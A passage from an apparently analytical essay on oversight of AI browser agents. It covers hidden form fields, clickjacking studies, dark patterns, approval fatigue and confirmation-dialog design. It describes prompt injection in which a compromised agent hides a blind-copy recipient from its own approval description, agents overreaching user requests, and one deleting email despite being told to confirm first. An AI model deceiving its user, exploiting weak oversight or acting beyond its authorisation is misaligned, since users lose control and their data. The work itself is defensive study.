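Gadgets also protect only the data the system holds. If the user has pasted a phone number into the chat, the agent can type it into any ordinary text box. A person can press a gadget by mistake, as in Roesner and colleagues' example of a noughts and crosses game in which the circles are really gadgets that share the player's location.

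Other designs try to infer what the user wants without a special button. *AWare* describes an approach that authorises whatever request follows a user's click, and notes that a malicious app can send its own request first. *AC4A* (2026) presents a system for agents in which the user can write a request such as "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule". A language model turns this into a formal permission, which the system enforces while keeping a log. The user can then leave the agent to work, which gadgets don't allow. But permission doesn't depend on what the user can see, and the system can also infer permissions from the task itself, in which case the user may never have considered them.

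### Training the model to leave hidden fields alone

Developers could also train the model to decline to fill in fields that its user can't see. The models in the Ghost Field study rarely did this on their own.

A model can learn to leave hidden fields alone only if its input shows which fields are hidden. A plain accessibility tree doesn't show this, so the harness would have to mark the hidden fields or supply a screenshot. But a harness that can detect hidden fields can also block writes to them, which is more reliable than depending on the model to avoid them.

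Training could still help where the visibility test is inconclusive, as with a box at 10% opacity. It could also discourage agents from filling in optional boxes that are in plain view. Developers could make pairs of forms that differ only in whether one box is visible, and reward the model for filling in the right boxes and finishing the task on both. Without the harmless version, where the box is visible, the model may just learn to refuse.

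Something similar happened when Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD on their own malicious pop-ups. The attacks' success rate fell from 91.5% to zero for the screenshot agent, and from 87.0% to zero for the agent that also had a list of controls. But the detector now flagged 38.9% and 76.7% of harmless pop-ups with the same layout, up from 1.1%. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups by their appearance. A model trained only on malicious forms might likewise flag harmless sign-up pages.

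Written warnings take less effort than training but did not help in these experiments. Depending on which of three warnings was in its prompt, the screenshot agent fell for 96.5% to 98.7% of the original pop-ups, slightly more than with no warning.

### Tools that bypass the page

Many websites have an API, which lets programs exchange data with the site without loading a web page, and some agents switch between the API and the browser. An agent could subscribe its user to the newsletter with a single API request containing the user's email address, phone number and postal address. A visible-only rule would have nothing to check because no form would appear on the screen.

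Lù and colleagues warn that an agent with a powerful API key may also bypass safeguards such as password prompts and two-factor authentication. They want websites to offer a new kind of interface designed for agents, which would limit what an agent can do and let the user pause it and change its instructions. They deliberately offer no prototype, so nobody can yet say how well this would work.

Some agents can also act outside the browser. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes OpenClaw, which can operate the user's own Chrome browser, read local files and run commands in a terminal. Restricting what such an agent does in the browser achieves little if it can send the same data from the terminal.

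A developer can take these tools away, and the agent can usually still do its job, because websites tend to offer more functions on their pages than through their APIs. The work will take longer and cost more. Alternatively, the developer can keep the tools and show the user the full contents of each request in a panel that websites can't alter, but the user then has to read a list of values instead of watching a familiar page.

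### What commercial agents do

Google describes protections that limit which sites its Chrome agent can use and check whether the agent's actions suit the task. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, vets those actions without exposure to untrusted web content. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about each proposed action and can veto it. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* adds that each task has a list of sites the agent may only read and a list of sites where it may also act.

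The site lists wouldn't protect the phone number on the newsletter form, because the agent has to be able to write to that site to subscribe. The critic might object if the user had asked to subscribe with an email address only, but if the user had said "fill in this form", it would need to know that the phone box was hidden. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* still calls the feature experimental and tells people to use it carefully.

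Anthropic's browser tool for developers comes closer to a visible-only rule by convention, leaving hidden elements out of what the model reads, but this doesn't limit what the model may write. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a further safeguard for people who control Claude in Chrome from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In automatic mode, a classifier by default blocks browser actions that could send page content, cookies or login details to another site. When the classifier approves an action, the extension generally skips its own check of the site. This safeguard probably wouldn't stop an agent from typing a phone number into the newsletter's own form, because the number isn't going to another site.

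The handbook also recommends giving the agent its own browser profile, with only the accounts it needs and no unlocked password manager. This removes much of the risk from autofill, and because it doesn't depend on visibility, it works even when every visibility check fails. For example, an agent that has only the user's email address can't enter a phone number in a hidden field.

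## Content that is on screen but goes unnoticed

A visible-only rule can limit an agent to what is on the screen, but it can't ensure that the user notices what is there. Suppose the newsletter site moves its hidden phone box into plain view under the email box, beside a pre-ticked option to receive marketing calls. The agent could enter the phone number, leave the option ticked and still follow the rule. Making the box visible helps the user only if they notice in time to stop the agent.

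### Attention, perception and action

In *Clickjacking Revisited* (2014), Akhawe, He and colleagues treat clickjacking as an attack on human perception. In their model, a person attends to something on the screen, understands what it is, and then acts. They admit the model is almost crude, but it is useful here because each step can fail while the control is fully visible.

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so a button at the edge of their view can change without their noticing. Clutter around an object makes it harder to identify out of the corner of the eye. Nearby movement also makes changes easier to miss, because the brain learns to ignore a part of the screen if irrelevant objects keep moving around it. Animated advertisements on ordinary pages may well have this effect unintentionally.

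Perception can fail even when a person is looking at the right place. A fast-moving object seems further along its path than it is, because the brain compensates for its own delay by predicting where the object will be. Poor contrast is a simpler cause. *When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 195 people noticed faint text in a phone app unprompted, although agents could read it.

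The last step can fail because people don't always take in the screen before they act. With practice, a series of movements, such as two clicks, becomes a single unit, and the brain sends the command for the second click along with the first. Someone who then notices an unexpected button may be unable to cancel the second click in time.

### Five games with a visible button

When Akhawe and colleagues did their experiments, W3C was drafting a standard based on InContext. It would count a click only if the control had been fully visible for a minimum time, 800 milliseconds by default. The researchers built five short games that satisfied this rule. In each, an imitation Facebook Like button was fully visible for one to three seconds before the click.

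One game tested peripheral vision by having players watch blocks fall in the top right corner of the screen and click in the bottom left corner to respond. After a while, the Like button replaced the area they were clicking. The game then paused so that the button would be on display for long enough before the next block fell, but the players were still watching the other corner.

Another game trained players to click on an asteroid and then, very quickly, on a mineral that always appeared the same distance above it. Once they had learned the sequence, the game put the mineral in a different place and the Like button where the second click would usually land.

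The researchers recruited players on Mechanical Turk in July 2013 and paid them 20 to 30 cents each. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures.

| What the game exploited | Players | Players counted | Share of those counted who were caught | Share of all players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false pointer that briefly veers off course | 122 | 71 | 99% | 57% |
| Peripheral vision | 103 | 86 | 55% | 46% |
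| A colour change that prompts a click | 124 | 62 | 53% | 27% |
| Misjudging a fast-moving object | 111 | 79 | 29% | 21% |
| A trained movement | 108 | 90 | 20% | 17% |

The paper's introduction gives the total of 568 players, but the success rates of 20% to 99% apply to only 388 of them. The researchers used a questionnaire to exclude people who had clicked the button knowingly, which is reasonable because they weren't tricked. But it also excluded anyone who hadn't seen the button and wouldn't have minded "liking" the game, even though those people had failed to notice a visible control. The true rates of not noticing are therefore uncertain, and the last column is a cautious lower figure. The paper also reports no comparison group that played the games without the tricks, so some of the clicks may have been ordinary accidents.

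Even the lower figures support the researchers' main argument that visibility for a minimum time is necessary for perception but not sufficient. The buttons were displayed for longer than the draft standard required, and many people still clicked on them by mistake. A longer minimum wouldn't have helped much in the peripheral vision game, because the players would have kept looking at the other corner.

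Unlike an ordinary sign-up form, these games were designed to keep players from noticing what was on screen. However, the researchers think a real attacker could do better than their prototypes by combining several tricks or adjusting the game to each player.

Someone watching an agent isn't doing the clicking, so trained movements matter much less. Attention and perception matter as much as before, but a lapse has different consequences. A distracted person using a page by hand usually does nothing, whereas an agent carries on when the person watching it is distracted.

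### People and agents on the same pages

*The Obvious Invisible Threat*, a 2025 study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, compared people with agents on pages where the manipulation was visible. The researchers altered pages from 19 real websites in six ways, producing 234 test pages, and gave them to six agents and 39 people. One agent was OpenAI's Operator, and the other five used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

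The alteration that most interested the researchers was fine print. A long privacy policy popped up before the task was finished. One clause was an instruction to enter personal details on another site, with a plausible reason such as checking the reader's identity. The clause was visible on screen, but in the kind of text that people don't read.

Of the 39 people, 38 (97.4%) accepted the policy, but people accept privacy policies all the time, and the study had no harmless policy for comparison. The more telling result is that 35 of the 39 (90%) then entered sensitive information that the task didn't call for.

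| What was on the page | Operator | Other five agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine print directing the reader to a malicious site | 18% | 41% to 74% | 90% |
| A box asking for irrelevant sensitive data | 8% | 18% to 77% | 74% |
| A link to a page that asks for such data | 0% | 3% to 38% | 38% |
| A paid subscription switched on in advance | 74% | 87% to 100% | 77% |
| An emotional appeal to buy a subscription | 0% | 0% to 3% | 69% |
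| A misleading link that freezes the page | 0% | 0% to 18% | 10% |

Each percentage is the share of cases in which the manipulation worked. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine print worked on agents because they give every sentence on the page much the same weight, so they read the clause and may obey it. They suggest it worked on people because people skim and agree to clauses they haven't read.

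The second row is the closest to the newsletter form. One flight lookup page also asked for the user's credit score, in a box that looked just like the others. On pages of this kind, 29 of 39 people filled in the extra box. A site that can no longer hide its phone box from agents could try displaying it.

People did better than five of the six agents at switching off the unwanted subscription, but it isn't clear by how much. In the tables, 77% of people left it on, slightly more than Operator did. The discussion in the full paper puts the figure at 36%, which would make people far better than any of the agents, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. People also finished every task, while Operator finished between 26% and 51% of them, depending on the manipulation. Operator tended to stop or ask the user whenever it met sensitive data, so some of its resistance was just reluctance to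 continue.

Some of these failures involved content that people did notice. Someone who buys a subscription after an emotional appeal, for example, has seen the appeal. The participants were also paid $3 and used invented personal details, so they had little to lose by leaving a subscription on or filling in an extra box. The researchers had told them to treat the details as their own and to avoid privacy violations, which may have made them a little more careful. The agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models would probably do better, while people presumably read privacy policies no more carefully now.

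### Using a page and watching an agent use it

Chen and colleagues take their human results as a sign that user supervision can't guarantee safety. But their 39 participants filled in the forms themselves instead of supervising an agent. The players in the 2014 games also did their own clicking, and the people in the phone study looked at screenshots or used the app by hand. These studies show that people miss things in plain view, but they don't measure how often someone would miss the same thing while an agent was doing the work.

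People might notice more or less when watching an agent than when doing the task themselves. A watcher doesn't have to find the right button or remember a postcode, so they have more attention to spare for anything odd. They may also miss a clause in the fine print but notice its effect, such as an unfamiliar site suddenly appearing when the agent obeys it. But watching is dull, the agent works quickly, and the user may have chosen to use an agent to avoid thinking about the task.

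Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern (a design that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box ticked in advance). They asked 22 people to do eight tasks by hand and to oversee Operator on the other eight. The overseers watched a recording of the agent and could either let it play on, which counted as approval, or skip it, which counted as an objection.

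Overseers fell for fewer dark patterns. The paper's text reports an improvement on 14 of the 16 patterns, but its table shows ten improvements, four ties and two patterns on which people did worse. Each figure is based on about 11 people, so the individual results are uncertain, although the overall improvement is fairly clear.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the watching. Tang and colleagues had deliberately picked the strongest agent from an earlier round of tests. In that round, Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns with nobody watching, and it stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings were similar, those five are the cases where the overseer's judgement mattered most:

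| Dark pattern | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Options selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important details presented as unimportant | 20% | 33% |
| An optional account that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Overseers did better than lone users on four of the five, but half of them still let the agent disclose the information, and two thirds missed the details that the page had played down. The last two rows involve things that look normal. One participant working alone explained that some websites require an account, and an overseer who believes this has no reason to object when the agent creates one.

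Some of the improvement came from overseers' caution. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This let them avoid the dark pattern without identifying it, but they presumably didn't get what they had asked for.

Watching the agent also changed where people looked. Four participants said they had paid attention only to the item the agent selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. Another said of the products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." The agent's activity works a little like the falling blocks in the 2014 game, drawing the eye to one place while something else happens elsewhere. On the newsletter form, a user might watch the email address appear letter by letter and never look at the option that was ticked from the start, because the agent never touches it.

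The results for awareness are in the same direction but weaker. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The screen layout made things easier to miss. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and the other showed the page. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the page changed so fast. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and someone working out whether the agent picked the cheapest bin bags isn't reading the small type next to the bags.

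These people were probably more attentive than real users, because they were on a video call of about an hour with a researcher, had nothing else to do and answered questions after each task. A user at home may be reading email while the agent works. Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Consent*, call it "invisible consent" when the agent answers a cookie notice on the user's behalf and the user doesn't know there was a decision to make. This can happen even though the notice and the click that dismisses it are both on screen.

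### Highlighting and slowing down

One reply is that developers can address users' inattention by having the agent's software outline the control it is about to use, darken the rest of the page, or pause briefly before any important step.

The 2012 clickjacking experiments by Huang and colleagues are reasonable evidence that delays help people who are clicking for themselves, but not that darkening the surroundings does.

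Akhawe and colleagues argued, but didn't test, that both measures would do badly against their games. A page could repeat the darkening effect for harmless reasons until people stopped responding to it. Requiring the cursor to rest on a control for a set time wouldn't have helped in the peripheral vision game, since the cursor was already there. They also thought the burden on users explained why so few companies had adopted such defences. Facebook asked for a second click on a Like button only when it already suspected fraud. The only defence they considered strong was a second click in an unpredictable place, but this amounts to asking for confirmation, which has its own problems when people see the same request repeatedly.

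The evidence about people watching an agent is indirect. Several of Tang and colleagues' participants missed actions because the page changed too quickly, so a slower agent would probably have helped them. Participants nearly always examined what the agent was doing when it explicitly asked them to, for instance before placing an order, so a well-timed signal seems to bring attention back. The researchers propose replacing the separate text panel with highlights on the page itself and adding easy ways to pause and undo, but they didn't test any of these changes.

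A delay should bother users less when an agent is doing the task than when they are doing it themselves. Waiting three seconds before every click would be maddening for someone using a mouse, but a user who has handed over a task may not mind if the agent pauses before entering a phone number. Pauses have to be rare enough to signal that a step matters, so the software needs to pick out the important steps. A pause also doesn't help a user who has left the room, unless the agent waits for them to come back.

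Highlighting works best for something the agent is about to do, because the software can identify the control involved. For example, it would draw the user's eye to the phone number field as the agent started typing there. The ticked option for marketing calls is harder to highlight because the agent doesn't act on it, so the software would have to look for choices the site had made in advance. Fine print is harder still. Outlining the Accept button would only show that the agent is about to accept a policy, which the user could probably have guessed. A useful highlight would have to mark the one clause that lets the site pass the user's details to another site, and the software would first have to read the whole policy and recognise that clause as a problem.

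## Asking the user to confirm an action

A highlight only helps a user who is looking at the screen. A confirmation dialog holds the action until the user approves it, so the agent can't carry on while the user reads email. The dialog can still fail if the user approves the action without reading the description, or if the description doesn't match what the agent is about to do.

Browsers and phones showed people approval prompts long before agents did, so there is plenty of evidence on whether people read them.

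### Browser warnings

In 2006, researchers asked 22 people to tell genuine websites from phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. When a warning about a site's security certificate appeared, 15 of them quickly clicked through it without reading it. Only one could later tell the researchers what it said. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) review this experiment and several others with similar results, but doubt that people behave normally in a laboratory. In one later experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

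Akhawe and Felt therefore measured how people responded to warnings during ordinary browsing, using data from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it. They recorded more than 25 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. Each warning filled the page but let the user continue.

| Reason for the warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
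| The site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always right. Certificate warnings are less reliable, because a badly configured server can trigger one as easily as an attack can. Chrome also repeated its certificate warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered the user's decision. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. Those two decisions count as continuing past 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

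Extra clicks don't seem to explain the difference between the browsers. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to dismiss, but 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Warnings do seem to work better when they interrupt people. Akhawe and Felt also review a simulated phishing attack on 60 people. None of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning fell for the attack, compared with 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and 90% of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which didn't block the page.

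These results are a reasonable argument for dialogs that stop the agent, provided the dialogs are rare and usually warn of a real danger. Most agents' approval requests are more like Chrome's certificate warning, because they appear often and the action is nearly always harmless.

### App permissions and consent forms

Android phones used to list an app's permissions just before installing it, such as the ability to read contacts or send text messages. In 2011, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online for *Android Permissions* and watched another 25 choose and install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the 25 people in the laboratory, 42% didn't know the list existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

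The list of permissions appeared after the user had pressed Download, and the user could only accept everything or cancel. Even so, 20% of the laboratory participants could describe cancelling an installation because of it. Felt and colleagues thought these users might protect others by reviewing the apps. That wouldn't work for most agent actions, because nobody else sees the form that the agent is about to submit.

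People also learn to accept prompts that look familiar. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell published a field experiment in which about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a consent dialog. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice sound voluntary reduced acceptance. The researchers concluded that years of licence agreements had taught people to accept anything that looked like one. If so, this habit may make users somewhat more likely to accept an agent's dialog, even the first time they see it.

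### Habituation

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt as it is repeated. Anderson, Vance and colleagues studied it by repeatedly showing people security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply by the second showing. It fell less when the warning looked different each time. This suggests that part of the problem arises before people decide whether a warning is worth reading, so telling them to be more careful may not help much.

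In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested dialogs designed to hold attention. Some only emphasised the important text, while others also stopped people from continuing until they had attended to it. In two experiments, participants saw what looked like a request to install a browser plug-in, with clues that it might be harmful. Those who had to attend to the text before continuing were less likely to ignore the clues. A third experiment first got people used to a repeated dialog whose highlighted text was useless, then put essential information there. People were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision with the dialogs that required attention as with an ordinary dialog.

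These designs work by taking up the user's time, so an agent can't use them for every action. Asking a user to retype the last digits of an account number seems reasonable before a large transfer, but a similar step before filling in each box on a newsletter form would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

The most detailed figures come from coding agents, which ask before they run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. When the agent instead presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

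Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline.

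Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with that classifier, so it had a reason to favor the classifier. The testers also weren't risking their own projects. The company doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random, and people who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click quickly. But a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that the prompts still look ineffective despite these objections.

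According to Anthropic, users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about coding agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking.

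People did much better in a browser game about approving commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. Players worked against the clock, and the average player missed about one threat in three. Of all the players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. About 7% approved everything.

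The players knew to look for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among dozens of routine ones and had no warning. This difference in expectations probably explains much of the gap between the two results, and the situation of real agents' users is more like that of the testers.

### A base-rate example

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent asks for approval 10,000 times in a year and ten of the requests are harmful. The user spends 33 seconds on each request and catches three quarters of the harmful ones. People did about that well with the best of four dialogs that Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, although half of the requests in their experiment were harmful.

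The user stops seven or eight harmful actions but spends 92 hours reading requests. If they also refuse 5% of the harmless requests, they make 500 mistaken refusals, about 98% of all their refusals. Each mistake interrupts the agent for no benefit, and a user in this position would soon learn to press Approve.

The example also shows why the catch rate is more informative than the approval rate. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of these requests, so the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports doesn't prove that users are careless. A user who caught 13.6% of the ten harmful requests would stop one or two of them, and one who caught 5% would probably stop none or one.

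Now suppose that software screens the requests first and passes on only 100 of them, including nine of the ten harmful ones.

| | Ask about every action | Ask only about flagged actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the user reads | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmful requests among them | 10 | 9 |
| Reading time, at 33 seconds each | 92 hours | 55 minutes |
| Harmful actions stopped, if the user catches three in four | 7 or 8 | about 7 |

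Screening gives nearly the same protection for a hundredth of the effort. In practice it would probably do better, since nobody reads 10,000 prompts with equal care. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly concludes that sending too many decisions to a person can make a system less safe. However, with screening, the tenth harmful action goes ahead without anyone seeing it.

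Users check confirmation requests less carefully when an agent is more reliable, because harmful requests are rarer. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to oversee the agent less as their confidence in it grew.

### Asking less often

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The third group set rules in advance,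 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's rules first, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people more discriminating, and the small difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. But 18 prompts in a day may be too few to test for fatigue, since participants in the first group spent less than two and a half minutes in total on them.

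Participants who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. More surprisingly, they then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 had been approved by a participant at the prompt. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment doesn't test that. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully random.

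Some approvals were reasonable, because an agent can go beyond what the user asked for without doing harm. In the first group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call they hadn't requested but may have welcomed.

Approving a plan for a particular task may work better than setting general rules. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise an agent on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person. The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did much less to help people stop a problematic action once it was visible. Chen and colleagues conclude that involving people more isn't enough, and that the interface has to make clear when they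 need to make a decision.

Anthropic found that users reject far more plans than single commands. People have opinions about plans and read them before the agent starts, although many of those rejections presumably had nothing to do with safety. But a plan can't describe a web page the agent hasn't opened yet. A user can approve "sign up for the newsletter with my email address" without learning that the form has a hidden phone number field, so the user also needs accurate information about the form when the agent fills it in.

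### What you see is what you sign

Even if the user reads the dialog, their approval is only useful if the dialog describes the action that the agent will perform. In work on digital signatures, this principle is called "what you see is what you sign". The person signing must see exactly what the signature covers, but they may not if someone who benefits from a mismatch controls the display.

Many agents write their own requests for approval, so a prompt injection that changes what the agent does can also change how it describes the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address, then describes everything about the email except the copy. A user who carefully compares that description with the original request will approve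 the email.

Kodathala and colleagues compared such descriptions with a card that separate software generates from the pending action. The card lists every recipient and value and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Fifteen AI models decided whether to approve 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. All 15 approved the blind copy when shown the agent's description but refused it when shown the card. Across all the harmful requests, they refused 30% with the description and 98% with the card.

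The card also led them to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none before. Most of these refusals happened because the card showed the dummy text that the researchers had used in place of real messages. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how often a human would notice an extra recipient. But it does show that the agent's description often lacked the information needed for a good decision, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped.

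### Payments and the Bybit theft

European payment rules already apply part of this principle. When someone approves a remote payment, they must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code must stop working if either changes. Kodathala and colleagues propose extending this to everything an agent asks to do, so that approval for a $40 payment to a shoe shop couldn't authorise $400 or a different recipient.

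The amount and payee are enough to confirm a bank transfer, but they leave out much of what an agent does, such as whether a payment renews every month or which attachment goes with an email. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, a modelled reviewer who saw only the amount and payee let through 20% of attacks, while one who saw the full card let through 6%. The researchers assumed the reviewer's error rates, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

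Approval can fail badly when the display is false, as it did in the February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The thieves took about $1.5 billion, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Several people had to sign before funds could leave the wallet, and they reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe. The attackers had tampered with the page so that the signers saw a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

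Requiring several signatures didn't help, because all the signers relied on the same false display. Their hardware devices received the real transaction but showed it as technical data that was hard to interpret.

### Tying the approval to the action

An accurate description can also become false if the action changes after the user approves it. To prevent this, the harness should store the exact action, show the user a description generated from the stored copy, and then perform only that copy. Kodathala and colleagues looked for this problem in software for building agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could test, three performed only the action the user had approved, four let the action change after approval, and one prevented some changes but not others.

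A web page can change while the user reads the dialog, so the harness's re-check also has to cover that time. If the values or the destination have changed, the harness should discard the approval and ask again, showing what is different.

The agent must also be unable to answer the prompt or skip it. Kodathala and colleagues describe an agent that asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both replies came from the person who had requested the reset, who was in the same conversation but didn't own the agent. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting email anyway. The harness itself therefore has to hold the action back until the user confirms it.

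### How much to show

People may not understand an action even when its description is generated from the action itself. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. In the browser game, the threat players missed most often was a command with a familiar name that ran a script, which sent data to an outside address. Players approved the command 64.7% of the time, even though the script's text was in the log just above the prompt.

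Hossain and colleagues measured how much different kinds of information help. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An injected instruction misleads the agent into copying the full invoices into a file called "report", and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user can't see the problem without knowing what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

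Eighty people made 12 decisions each, using one of four dialogs. Half of the requests broke an instruction that the user had given.

| What the dialog showed | Approved harmful requests | Approved legitimate requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
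| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further and saved some time, but with only 20 people per dialog, the extra improvement could be due to chance. It didn't help when the problem depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two dialogs. Even with the best dialog, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests overall, and they had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent rarely misbehaves.

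A summary can also make people too confident. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also increased their false confidence. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed their own dialog to link each statement to the recorded events behind it, and to report missing evidence instead of treating it as a sign of safety.

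### A dialog for the newsletter form

Suppose the user tells the agent, "Sign me up with my email address." The agent also has the user's phone number and is about to enter it in the hidden phone box. A dialog that reads "Subscribe to the newsletter?" gives the user no reason to object. A better dialog would have the following parts.

| Part of the dialog | On the newsletter form | Where the harness gets it |
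|---|---|---|
| The request | "Sign me up with my email address" | the user's own words |
| The destination | the web address that will receive the data, with a warning if it belongs to another site | the form |
| The values | the email address, the phone number and "yes" to marketing calls | the data the browser is about to send |
| Hidden data | a note that the page doesn't display the phone box | a comparison with the rendered page |
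| The consequence | the site will get a phone number that the request didn't mention | a comparison of the values with the request |

The agent should not write any of the confirmation request. If the developer includes the agent's explanation at all, it should appear below the rest and be labelled as the agent's. Such an explanation made almost no difference to the 15 AI models in Kodathala and colleagues' experiment, but a fluent paragraph may persuade people more easily than a list of values.

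Kodathala and colleagues' confirmation card puts each value in quotation marks, marks invisible characters, and shortens long runs of blank space that could push something important off the screen. It also keeps field names separate from its own headings, since a site or agent could otherwise name a field "Verified" and make it look like part of the dialog.

Showing every hidden value would make the dialog harder to read. The security token is a random string that the user can't judge, so the harness can reduce it to a line such as "one unchanged security value" that the user can expand. If a script has changed a hidden value into something the harness can't interpret, the harness should report the change in the dialog and mark the contents as unknown.

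A page can read data as the agent types it, so the harness should ask the user for confirmation before the agent enters any personal data. The request should list the values the agent intends to type and the boxes they will go in. At submission, the harness can check the form again and interrupt the user only if something differs from what they approved. An ordinary sign-up would then need one dialog, or none if the agent was entering only the email address the user had told it to use.

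Even for this dialog, the harness can't derive everything from the action. It can inspect what the browser will send when the agent presses Subscribe, but not what the site will do in response. If the button also starts a paid plan, the only sign of it may be a line of small print on the page. The harness can copy any nearby price into the dialog and label it as the site's own statement, but it can't confirm that the site will charge that amount.

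## What incidents with AI browsers show

Even a good confirmation dialog can't show the user what a site will do after the agent presses Subscribe. The argument for limiting agents to visible actions depends on harm appearing on screen in time for the user to stop it. We can test that premise against published attacks on AI browsers, because the accounts usually describe what the agent did and where the stolen data went.

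Almost all of these attacks are demonstrations in which researchers set up a malicious page, email or browser extension, ran an AI browser against it and reported the flaw to the vendor. The demonstrations show that an attack can work, but rarely how often. Researchers have also found live sites that target agents, although nobody has confirmed that any of these sites attacked an agent successfully outside a test.

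### Attacks that a watching user might have stopped

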